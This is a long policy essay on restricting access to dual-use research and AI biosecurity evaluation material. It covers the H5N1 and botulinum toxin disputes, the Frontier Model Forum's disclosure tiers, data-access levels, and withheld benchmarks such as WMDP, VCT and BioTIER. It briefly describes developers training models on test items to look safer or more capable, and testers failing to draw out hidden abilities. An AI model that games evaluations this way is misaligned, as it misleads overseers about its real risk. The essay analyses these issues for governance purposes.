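The obligation to countries that supply virus samples may have been the hardest problem. WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework links access to flu samples with sharing the benefits of research on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the United States withheld results, some countries might conclude that it was breaking this bargain and become less willing to send samples. Withholding results to prevent a deliberate pandemic could therefore have weakened monitoring for natural ones. Adding every supplying country to the list of approved readers would have eased the complaint but made a leak more likely.

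An AI developer's test file raises fewer of these difficulties because no country has supplied samples for it, and the developer can choose a few reviewers and bind them by contract. In 2012 the government was trying to serve a whole scientific field, under several countries' laws, after a public announcement. *Science* accepted a tiered-access arrangement for a different paper in 2025.

### The arguments for withholding and for publishing

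The board started from the size of the possible harm in making its first recommendation. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the question that troubled the board's members, which was whether the knowledge could let someone make a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. If the answer might be yes, even a small chance of misuse justifies caution, because nobody can retract a method once it is public.

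Redaction also seemed to withhold fairly little that most readers needed. The most important finding for health officials was that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which scientists had not known before, and the journals could report this without the method. Only specialists needed the remaining details, and the board wanted them to have access.

Keim called the researchers' pause "an Asilomar moment", after the 1975 meeting in California at which biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering. He was appealing to a tradition of scientists restraining themselves before governments force them to. But Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Holtcamp that scientists had not regulated themselves in any meaningful way, that the public and policymakers should oversee such work, and that neither team should have done the experiments.

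Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, thought its first decision was better than its second. After voting against the release of Fouchier's paper, he wrote to NIH that a flawed review process had produced flawed decisions. NIH replied to his assertions. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the second review relied partly on unpublished data and a classified briefing.

Many scientists regarded the restrictions as censorship. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, reacted so strongly that he and other members later regretted the tone, van der Bruggen recalled. They argued that other laboratories need the methods to check whether a result is right, and that researchers who cannot check results may prepare for the wrong threat.

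The publishing side could also argue that the board had acted too late. Fouchier had already described his findings in Malta, and a completed manuscript is very hard to contain. Lewis and colleagues add that a public quarrel over whether to release information can itself be harmful, because potential attackers can learn from it which approaches specialists fear most. This is an attention hazard, and the board's intervention probably created a larger one than routine publication would have. The details were still hazardous, because they could help someone who had only heard about the danger work out how to cause it.

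*Nature*'s editors reached the firmest conclusion, deciding that in future they would not consider redacting key details from any paper or limiting them to selected readers. The journal had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which supported full publication, and the editors stressed that they did not have to follow outside recommendations.

That policy is understandable, because journal editors are poorly placed to vet readers in dozens of countries. But it means they can only publish a dangerous paper in full or reject it, and a rejected author can go to another journal or post the work online. If a later paper were more dangerous, someone other than the editors would still have to run a system for controlling access to it.

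### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government had a legal power that the Americans lacked, though it wasn't designed for scientific papers. European rules required a license to export certain goods and technical information that could contribute to weapons. On March 7, 2012, while the American board was preparing for its second review, health minister Edith Schippers told the Dutch parliament that these rules applied to detailed information about the modified virus. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that Fouchier would need a permit to send it outside the European Union, which would include sending it to *Science* in Washington. A timeline from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021) notes that the Dutch saw the license as the only instrument available.

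Fouchier argued that his work was basic science, which the rules exempted. According to van der Bruggen, his position was not entirely consistent, because at other times he described the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. After the American board changed its mind, Fouchier said he was prepared to publish without a permit, Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov’t?*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

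Fouchier eventually applied for the license under protest. On April 23, the government held an international expert meeting on the risks and benefits of publication. He submitted his application on April 24, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). The responsible minister announced on April 27 that he would grant the license, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch government (2012).

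Erasmus Medical Center then went to court over the principle. On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that publishing without a license would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* notes that other researchers in the Netherlands would also need permits for similar H5N1 studies.

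In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. UNODA's timeline dates the decision to June 22, while Arms Control Law gives July 15. Both attribute the annulment to procedure: Erasmus had already obtained the license, so it had nothing to appeal, and the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been entitled to demand a license.

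The government considered the result a vindication of its approach. Erasmus was no longer subject to an adverse ruling but had not obtained a favorable one. Van der Bruggen thought that most people involved still expected researchers to apply for a license. A scientist who wanted a clear answer would have to go to court, either before applying or after the government refused a license, which would delay publication.

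The courts also left practical questions open. A paper in a Dutch journal might not formally count as an export from the European Union, but people outside the EU could read it online within minutes. The same reasoning might cover emails and conference talks, although Van der Bruggen found it slightly ridiculous to imagine scientists seeking licenses for them.

The Royal Netherlands Academy had proposed a standing commission that scientists could consult throughout a project about security and political risks outside their expertise. In October 2014 the government rejected the idea, saying its export control and biosecurity offices already had the necessary knowledge. The Academy replied that misuse involves more than exports, and that neither office was independent of the government.

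Although the license had legal force, it could not have solved the problem that the Americans had failed to solve. It let officials permit or block an export, but it did not create a trusted group of readers or a place to keep the details. A refusal would have stopped *Science* from printing the paper and also kept the information from health agencies outside Europe, unless the government licensed them separately.

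### The botulinum toxin sequence

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health redacted two of their own papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* on their own initiative. While investigating a case of infant botulism, they had found what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in about 40 years, and they reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. They left out the toxin's genetic sequence so that nobody could use the sequence to make the toxin before an antitoxin was ready.

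Conditions for withholding details were much better for the paper on a new botulinum toxin than they had been for the H5N1 papers. The authors proposed the omission, and the journal agreed, waiving its usual requirement to deposit sequences in a public database. The sensitive part was a single item that they could remove while keeping the rest readable. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the journal planned to publish the sequence after someone developed an antitoxin.

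In an accompanying editorial, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and member of the biosecurity board, welcomed the attempt as a test case for the middle ground that he and Imperiale later proposed to revive. He cautioned that withholding data could only gain time, and that doing it casually or often would damage research. Fouchier saw less reason to publish at all, and asked the journalist Helen Branswell why the researchers had not waited until an antitoxin existed.

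The journal's editors and HHS soon disagreed about whether the government had approved the arrangement. The editors wrote that the authors had consulted several government agencies and received approval to publish without the sequence. Stephen Arnon, who led the research, told a newspaper that federal recommendations on the risks had been clear, Medical Xpress (2013) reported. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) wrote on behalf of HHS that officials had spoken with Arnon but had not seen the manuscripts, approved publication or recommended withholding the sequence.

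The accounts may be compatible if officials discussed the danger in general terms and Arnon took this as advice. But nobody outside those conversations could tell who was responsible for the decision, or whom to ask to reverse it. A developer that withholds test results after "consulting" a government can leave its readers with the same uncertainty.

Other laboratories' more urgent complaint was that, without the sequence or the bacterial strain, they could not confirm that the toxin was new or that existing antitoxins failed against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the strain in 2011 and received it only in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014). An Army medical researcher told NPR that having the information two years earlier would have given his colleagues a head start.

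When CDC scientists finally tested the toxin, their results contradicted the alarming part of the claim. NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reports that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile protected mice, and that tests in nerve cells gave the same result. The toxin appeared to be a natural hybrid of known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory team, told CIDRAP that the Californian researchers may have used an older, less potent antitoxin, though she described this as a guess.

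Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, about 14 months after the original papers. They knew of the CDC's early findings and consulted the agency first. The CDC and its partners at the University of Wisconsin published their full results in June 2015. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), written by a group that included two of the discoverers, concluded that only part of the toxin resembles a known type and that the rest is immunologically distinct. It accepted that existing antitoxin neutralizes the toxin, but found the antitoxin less potent against it than against the known type.

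The redaction had therefore protected the public from a smaller danger than the researchers believed. It also made their mistake harder to find, because the case for secrecy rested on the claim that no antitoxin worked, and secrecy kept other laboratories from testing that claim. Lewis and colleagues make the related criticism that limiting access reduced the number of groups that could have worked on a treatment if one had been needed.

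None of this shows that the researchers should have published the sequence at once. In 2013 they had experimental grounds for thinking that the toxin could defeat existing treatment, and wrongly publishing the sequence might have done far more harm than wrongly withholding it. The more serious error was the delay in letting competent outsiders check the findings.

Keim reached much the same view in a commentary on the CDC results. As CIDRAP recounts, he praised the authors for recognizing the risk and the journal for publishing a warning without the dangerous part. He also approved of how vetted laboratories eventually received the strain, under the federal rules for dangerous agents, but thought they could have had it sooner, perhaps even before the papers appeared.

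Keim's main objection concerned the sequence. Registered laboratories could exchange the bacteria through an established system, but no such system existed for information about them, so other researchers had to work out the sequence again. Keim argued that the authors could have shared it confidentially under material transfer agreements, the contracts laboratories already use to exchange samples. He also worried that scientists might use security as a pretext for shutting out competitors. To prevent that, he suggested giving sensitive data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the authors would have to release it.

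## Sorting evaluation material by who may see it

Keim's suggestions about the botulinum toxin concerned one sequence, but an AI developer's test file holds many kinds of material. For each kind, the developer must decide whether to publish it, show it to trusted experts or keep it almost entirely to itself.

The American biosecurity board (NSABB) had a method for such decisions before the H5N1 dispute. *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, an extract from a framework it proposed in 2007, divides the decision into content, timing and distribution. Authors can release the work as it is, add context or remove details. They can release it immediately or wait for an agreed endpoint, such as a change that lowers the risk. They can let anyone read it, limit it to people with a need to know, or not publish it at all. The board wanted restrictions to be rare,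 and it pointed out that anyone who limits access must identify who should have it and in what circumstances, which nobody managed to do during the H5N1 dispute in 2012.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 18, 2025) offers a scheme designed for biological tests of AI models. The forum is an industry body whose members, including Amazon and Meta, develop AI. The brief reflects those companies' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts, and its recommendations are general and non-binding.

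The forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to share, while NSABB's default put it on whoever wants to restrict. The scheme covers 18 kinds of information, with an asterisk marking the eight whose tier may change with the test result.

| Tier | Information | Reason for the placement |
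|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | Shows the scope of the test without sensitive detail |
| Public | Scientific domain | Gives readers context for the results |
| Public | High-level evaluation methods | Let outside experts assess the results and help the public trust them |
| Public | Methods of public benchmarks | The tests are already open, and public discussion improves them |
| Public | Participant profile | Readers need to know how expert the participants were to judge whether the results are valid |
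| Public | Models tested* | Other researchers can put the results in context and repeat or extend the test |
| Public | Task examples* | Make the results tangible and help others design good tests |
| Public | Analysis methodology* | Lets scientists check the credibility of the results and build on them |
| Public | Key high-level findings* | Support trust in the developer's safety claims |
| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Support that trust too, so the forum wants them in full |
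| Public | Study limitations | Prevent misreadings and help improve later tests |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models* | Experts need to discuss them in detail, but wide release is risky |
| Trusted networks | In-depth evaluation methods | Useful to specialists, but may include hazardous or proprietary material |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis and interpretation* | Expert comment improves the methods, but hazardous results could help or attract attackers |
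| Trusted networks | Model enhancements* | Explain how testers raised a model's performance, which could also help someone misuse it |
| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities* | Attackers could exploit them |
| Private | Training data used to raise biology scores | Carries misuse risks and attention hazards, and may be proprietary |
| Private | Private datasets | Only people who need them for a decision should have them, because the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits |

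"Trusted networks" include relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third parties that help with the exchange. The company can still share private material externally, but only with people who have direct responsibility for the risk, such as an evaluator or a national security agency.

Some details are redacted even in the public tier. For instance, a benchmark report should print one example question but leave out hazardous details such as the name of a virus. Some information may also be withheld from the trusted tier. The forum would keep threat models for the most severe attacks mostly private, and would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or even more narrowly.

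The experts disagreed most visibly about model enhancements, such as extra tools or further training given to a model before a test. Many wanted developers to publish them, but the forum did not find enough agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggests publishing something more general instead, such as the number of hours testers spent. Leaving out the details is an important gap, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried to raise it.

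The placement of private datasets may cause problems for outside reviewers. These datasets would normally include a developer's unpublished questions, and a university specialist could belong to a trusted network and still not see them. The Frontier Model Forum says in a footnote that sharing them with trusted networks may sometimes be worthwhile, so a reviewer would need an exception to see the most important evidence.

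The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that member companies have confidentially exchanged information on model vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under a voluntary agreement. The forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other AI developers. It may add channels that include governments, but the exchanges it has reported so far are between companies.

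### When the result changes the tier

The same fact can be harmless in one report and useful to an attacker in another. An attacker gains very little from the name of a model that failed a virology test, but if the model did well and has weak safeguards, the attacker learns which model to use.

The forum's guidance on naming models is not entirely consistent. The forum favors naming a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem. But it also advises developers not to publish which model has an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk, and does not mention an exception for public models. A developer that finds such a weakness in a released model could use the guidance to justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

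Some experts want more openness in every category when a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability (an "inability safety claim"). They argue that disclosure should be less hazardous in this case, since the evaluator has already checked for the ability and not found it. They also want outsiders to be able to test the claim, because the decision to release the model may depend on it.

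The argument about lower hazard works only if the test was sound. If the testers failed to draw out an ability the model has, the developer would be most open about a model whose danger it had underestimated. But outsiders are more likely to catch that mistake if they can see how the developer ran the test. So the case for openness seems strong for methods and analysis but is much weaker for the question set, since correct answers to hazardous questions remain correct however badly a model does.

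The forum accepts that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Outside reviewers then matter more than usual, because the public can check almost nothing.

Specific vulnerabilities start in the private tier. The forum suggests that developers may share them more widely after fixing them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A fix removes the immediate danger, at least in that model. A time limit prevents a developer from keeping a vulnerability secret indefinitely by never fixing it, but the vulnerability may still be exploitable when the limit expires. Before sharing the details, the developer would have to check whether other models have the same vulnerability. In the meantime, it can warn a trusted network that a model is exploitable without identifying the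 model or the method.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer pays specialists to write a virology question-and-answer benchmark and keeps the questions unpublished. It tests an unreleased model, and a group of virologists answers the same questions for comparison. The testers also try the model with extra tools and further training and find one weakness in its safeguards. The developer could apply the forum's categories as follows.

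| Part of the report | If the score is low | If the score crosses the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | Public |
| Scientific domain | Public, including "virology" | Public as "biology"; the developer may withhold "virology" |
| High-level methods | Public, with one redacted question | Public, with one redacted question |
| Participant profile | Public | Public, perhaps in general terms |
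| Models tested | Public | Not public before release if the name could significantly increase the risk |
| Task examples | Public if harmless | Public if harmless; otherwise trusted networks or private |
| Analysis methodology | Public | Public in outline; trusted networks for details that point to misuse |
| Key high-level findings | Public, including accuracy, the virologists' score and the risk level | Public, but perhaps only the risk level |
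| Study limitations | Public | Public |
| Fully specified threat model | Trusted networks | Trusted networks, or private if the threat is very severe |
| In-depth methods | Trusted networks | Trusted networks |
| Detailed analysis, such as scores by topic | Trusted networks, with an outline in public | Trusted networks or private |
| Model enhancements | Trusted networks, with the effort spent made public | Trusted networks or private |
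| Specific vulnerability | Private until fixed or for a set time | Private until fixed or for a set time |
| Training data | Private | Private |
| Private dataset of questions and answers | Private | Private |

The forum's two remaining categories, methods and results of public benchmarks, do not apply because the questions are unpublished. If the developer also ran a public benchmark, it would normally report the methods and results in full. It could use STREAM for the public parts, a reporting standard that *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes as a checklist for developers.

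The experts who want more openness for inability claims would probably publish more of the in-depth methods and detailed analysis after a low score. The question set would be the hardest part to release. The developer could treat the set as one block, as the table does, or sort its questions by hazard, as the refusal benchmark *BioTIER* (2026) does with its risk sets.

Changing the tier after a bad result can itself hint at that result. If the developer usually names virology as the subject and then writes only "biology", attentive readers may guess why. The developer could avoid this by always naming the broader field, but readers would then learn less from its reassuring reports. Withholding the model's name works only temporarily, because a system card has to identify the model it accompanies.

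### Biosecurity Data Levels

A separate proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts the data that developers use to train biological AI models, such as models that work with genetic sequences instead of text. It sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each type of data could help a model gain dangerous abilities. The levels do not cover benchmark questions, transcripts or scores.

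Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and imposes no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Users would need managed access, and the data provider would keep logs. Level 2 covers data on properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and users would have to prove who they are. Level 3 covers data on dangerous properties of viruses likely to infect humans, and someone would have to approve each use. Level 4, the most restricted, covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms, and users would go through screening first. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside trusted research environments, which are secure systems that let them analyze data without taking it away.

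Restricting the data makes more sense than restricting the models if many groups release models for anyone to download. *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) quotes Moritz Hanke, who co-wrote the proposal, making this case. Some evidence suggests this could work. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and both models performed poorly on some related tasks.

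The two schemes differ most in who decides and when. Under the forum's tiers, a developer sorts its own material and may move it to another tier after seeing the score. Bloomfield and colleagues would have researchers assign a level before collecting any data, using rules from an independent board. A committee would then review their choice by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal. This leaves less room to choose a convenient level after seeing the data. It would suit an AI evaluation less well, because nobody knows before the test whether the transcripts will contain anything dangerous.

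The authors call their examples of data types preliminary. They assume that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely related to that ability, and that data on what viruses do matters more than genetic sequences alone. However, some models already make useful predictions about viruses from sequences alone. If models generalize well enough from such limited data, the levels will need revision. The proposal covers only newly created data, and the authors think it can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

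Nobody has measured how much data the levels would restrict. Jassi Pannu, another of the authors, agreed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that about 99 percent would remain open, but described this as a guess. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, supports tiered access to data but considers it an open question whether the controls need to cover only data linked to human pathogens or much more.

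Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, objects that this exemption would be hardest to apply at the start of an outbreak. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered cells, and vaccine developers were using the results. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and it might not have convened by then.

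The post's author supports the proposal and considers this an implementation problem. The first genome would probably have been less affected than the later studies, since plain sequences belong in level 1. But delaying those studies by even a few weeks could have been harmful. A rule that lifted restrictions automatically, for example when a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of cases, might avoid the wait for a panel, but it would also make data on a dangerous virus available based on very little information.

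### How sorting goes wrong

The forum's cautious default makes it easy to withhold too much. If a developer needs high confidence that a detail is harmless before publishing it, doubtful details will usually stay restricted, even when they would help others improve a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the extreme case of a developer that publishes nothing about an outside assessment. This minimizes the risk of exposing sensitive material, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer dealt with the problems the assessors found. The botulinum researchers' mistake lasted longer for a similar reason.

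A developer can at least disclose that it is withholding something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level scheme that lets researchers restrict material if they register its existence and their reasons, then release it once the risk falls or protections exist. This would make restrictions harder to forget, but entries for especially sensitive material would have to be vague enough not to create an attention hazard.

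Sorting items one at a time can also miss hazards that arise from combining them. NSABB advised researchers to ask whether information would be dangerous only in combination with other information, and whether that other information was already available. Suppose the developer in the example publishes the model's name in a system card, describes its extra tools at a conference and later releases a chart of the topics on which it beat the virologists. Each disclosure might pass review on its own, but together they would show an attacker which model to use, for what and with which tools. Classification rules account for such combinations, but the forum's tiers include no check for them. A developer could add one by comparing each planned disclosure with everything it has already released.

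Trusted recipients can create the same problem by pooling what they receive. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported giving different threat models to different bodies, depending on their clearance or legal role. This limits what any one recipient can leak, but it may leave the developer as the only one who sees all the threat models.

The person sorting the file may also have an interest in the outcome. A developer has commercial reasons to call an embarrassing result hazardous, and a reader who cannot see the result cannot tell whether it is. Classification rules prohibit officials from doing this, but the forum's brief has no such rule for developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer planned to inform governments when a model reached critical capabilities but kept discretion over what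 to tell them. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. The workshop participants thought that people who know of risks may have strong reasons to suppress the information if the law does not protect them for disclosing it.

University researchers may instead favor open release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another University of Virginia post, notes that promotion committees reward open publications, code and models, and mostly do not recognize managed access as a contribution. Restricting access to a hazardous benchmark could therefore hurt the careers of the researchers who built it.

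Handing the decision to an outside organization does not necessarily solve the problem. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* criticizes GISAID, a nongovernmental database of virus sequences, for cutting off leading research initiatives without justification. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter that neither funds the scientists nor opposes them, and they think complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for pathogen data. The guaranteed deadlines and right of appeal they propose would guard against arbitrary refusals. An arbiter for AI evaluations would need similar rules. It would also have to read the most hazardous parts of many companies' files, which would make it an attractive target for theft.

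## Benchmarks with questions held back

People who write biology benchmarks have two reasons to keep the questions private. Some questions or answers may be hazardous, and even harmless ones, once published, can end up in the internet text that developers use to train language models. A model trained on the questions and answers may repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes later scores unreliable because nobody can tell how much of a score comes from memorization.

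How long the questions need to stay private depends on why they were withheld. If contamination is the only worry, the owners can publish the questions once they stop using the test, but hazardous questions need to stay private even after that.

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is on a test of knowledge, which in this field means more dangerous. It can cause a worse error for the public on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer could train the model to refuse those exact requests and little else, which would make it look safer than it is.

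The Frontier Model Forum's tiers would keep unpublished question sets private by default, but benchmark owners also use other arrangements. Some remove the hazardous items and publish the rest, or print a few samples. Others hold back a subset, approve each request for access, or keep the set and run it on other people's models.

### WMDP: publishing after removal

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), publishing every question that passed a review for hazards. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), they objected to the private tests that governments and large developers were using, arguing that private testing kept other researchers from working on the problem and that each test covered only a few routes to harm. The first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000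 to develop. The benchmark had 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper.

The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step, a neighboring topic or a single component. The team then removed sensitive questions in stages. It immediately dropped any question that a specialist flagged as worrying. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked every question in those subjects. The team also assessed the set, with help from outside lawyers, against US export rules, including the Export Administration Regulations.

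The team took 122 sensitive questions out of the biology set and kept them as a private test, which let them check whether the public questions were a fair stand-in for the more dangerous ones. They tested two models on both sets before and after "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Each model scored about the same on the public and private questions both times. The Center for AI Safety, which convened the project, cites this in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, as evidence that unlearning the public material also removes the more hazardous knowledge.

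The check used only two models, and a score on 122 questions can be off by as much as nine percentage points by chance, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Outsiders cannot repeat it without the private questions. Holding back a subset was still a good idea, because it let the owners test the published part without releasing the rest, and they could use it later to look for contamination. If a new model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it had probably seen the public ones in training.

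WMDP scores rose quickly. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary co-written by one of WMDP's creators, reports a score of about 87 percent for OpenAI's o1 model, compared with 60 percent for human experts. By then the questions had been public for about a year, and a reader could not tell from the score whether o1 had memorized them.

Researchers still use the benchmark to compare unlearning methods, which a shared public test makes easy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) made models forget a collection of documents supplied with WMDP, then measured success partly by how far their WMDP scores fell. However, the biology documents that Li and colleagues collected include papers the question writers had worked from, so a method could lower the score while leaving related knowledge in place. The 122 private questions would be a somewhat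 better check, though they come from the same writers.

### The Virology Capabilities Test: samples for the public, more for developers

WMDP mostly tests knowledge, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, tests whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that evaluates AI models, developed VCT with the Center for AI Safety and others.

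According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 specialists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other specialists reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team discarded questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. SecureBio also excluded a small portion of virology that it considered too hazardous to test, so even the full set does not directly measure how a model handles the most dangerous material. SecureBio says the test does not measure hazard as such, because scientists use the techniques it covers every day for beneficial research.

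The public can read about the design and the scores, and AI Frontiers printed one sample question. SecureBio's launch post gives an email address for questions about the test but no terms of access. At least one developer has run the test itself, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows. In its published principles for model assessment, SecureBio now commits to disclosing which of its evaluations it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public.

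SecureBio also runs the test for others, and it ran VCT and an updated version, VCT-v2, on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. In private evaluations for developers, it withholds the solutions and scoring information. It reports only overall statistics so that the developer cannot pick out particular tasks and tune the model to them. It also forbids firms to train on any part of the test.

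These rules keep the test usable for longer. But a developer that doubts its result has little to examine, because it does not know which answers SecureBio marked wrong or why. A government reviewer who receives the same summary also lacks this information.

### What a small sample costs a reviewer

A benchmark's owner might offer a reviewer a random sample of questions as a compromise. The reviewer can then judge whether those questions are hard and their answers sound while most of the set stays private, but a small sample is a poor way to check a score.

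When VCT came out, the best model was OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8 percent on the 322 questions. The usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For o3, p(1 − p) is about 0.246. Dividing by 322, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.054, or roughly 5 percentage points. Now suppose a reviewer runs the model on 32 of the questions, about a tenth of the set, and happens to get the same score.

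| Questions | Margin, in percentage points | Range around 43.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 322 (the full set) | 5.4 | 38 to 49 |
| 161 | 7.7 | 36 to 51 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 34 to 54 |
| 32 | 17.2 | 27 to 61 |

With 32 questions, the reviewer could conclude that the model had probably beaten the virologists, who averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. But the reviewer could not reliably distinguish o3 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6 percent, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6 percent. The reviewer also could not show that a developer had understated its model's score by ten points. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

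These margins apply when a score is used to predict performance on other questions of the same kind. For a reviewer who only wants to verify the developer's result on these 322 questions, the margin is slightly smaller, about 16 points instead of about 17, because the sample already covers a tenth of them.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and that the reviewer's sample is random. If several questions test the same technique, the true margin is wider. If the developer chooses the sample, the formula offers no protection. To prevent this, the developer can number the questions and the reviewer can then draw numbers at random.

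The 2025 scores are out of date. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, that model scored about 61 percent on both VCT and VCT-v2, roughly three points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6 percent. The scores exclude questions that the model refused and come from a variant with its biological filters turned off, so they measure what the model can do, and ordinary users would get less help.

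A three-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either score. The comparison is probably more reliable than those margins suggest, because both models took the same test and SecureBio repeated it at least ten times. A reviewer with 32 questions would have almost no chance of detecting the difference.

SecureBio designed VCT-v2 to make it harder to reach the right answer through shortcuts that bypass the knowledge being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra did about equally well on both versions, so shortcuts probably do not explain much of its score, unless the new version is easier in other respects, which only someone who has seen both sets of questions can check.

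### BioTIER: whom a model should answer, and who may see the prompts

SecureBio released *BioTIER* in July 2026 to measure whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The prompts fall into three sets, each with a rule about whom a model should answer.

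| Set | Prompts | Whom a model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except researchers who are checking that developers have removed this material from training data |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first two sets make up the "refuse" part of the benchmark and the third makes up the "permit" part, so a developer cannot score well on both by making its model refuse everything. The third set includes ordinary biology questions as well as harmless questions about risky subjects, which an overcautious model is most likely to refuse.

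SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request access to the prompts. Developers can use the benchmark before they release a model. The *BioTIER* paper also offers the data behind its results, on reasonable request, to organizations with a track record in AI safety research. Neither document explains how SecureBio verifies applicants or how quickly it decides.

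The rules on who may read a prompt can be looser or stricter than the rules on who should get an answer to it. A developer's safety team may read the 249 most dangerous prompts, although almost nobody should get a model to answer them. A student should get an answer to every question in the harmless set, but the published terms make no exception for the student to download those questions. Although these 144 questions are harmless, the risk of contamination can justify withholding them, because a developer could train a model to answer them while it still refused similar ones.

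SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, giving each model every prompt ten times. Individual models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the dangerous prompts, and most answered nearly all the harmless ones. SecureBio shows both measures side by side on a public refusal tracker, which it updates as new models appear.

The tracker is useful partly because safeguards change after release, so a single published score can soon be out of date. When SecureBio repeated the test on four models within about three months, the refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points for one model, fallen by 15 and 12 points for two others, and barely changed for the fourth.

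A public ranking of refusals also helps people with bad intentions find the least careful models. SecureBio argues that publishing will lead developers to compete to do well on both measures, and that regulators need a common standard. Those benefits seem to justify publishing overall scores, which reveal little about any particular subject.

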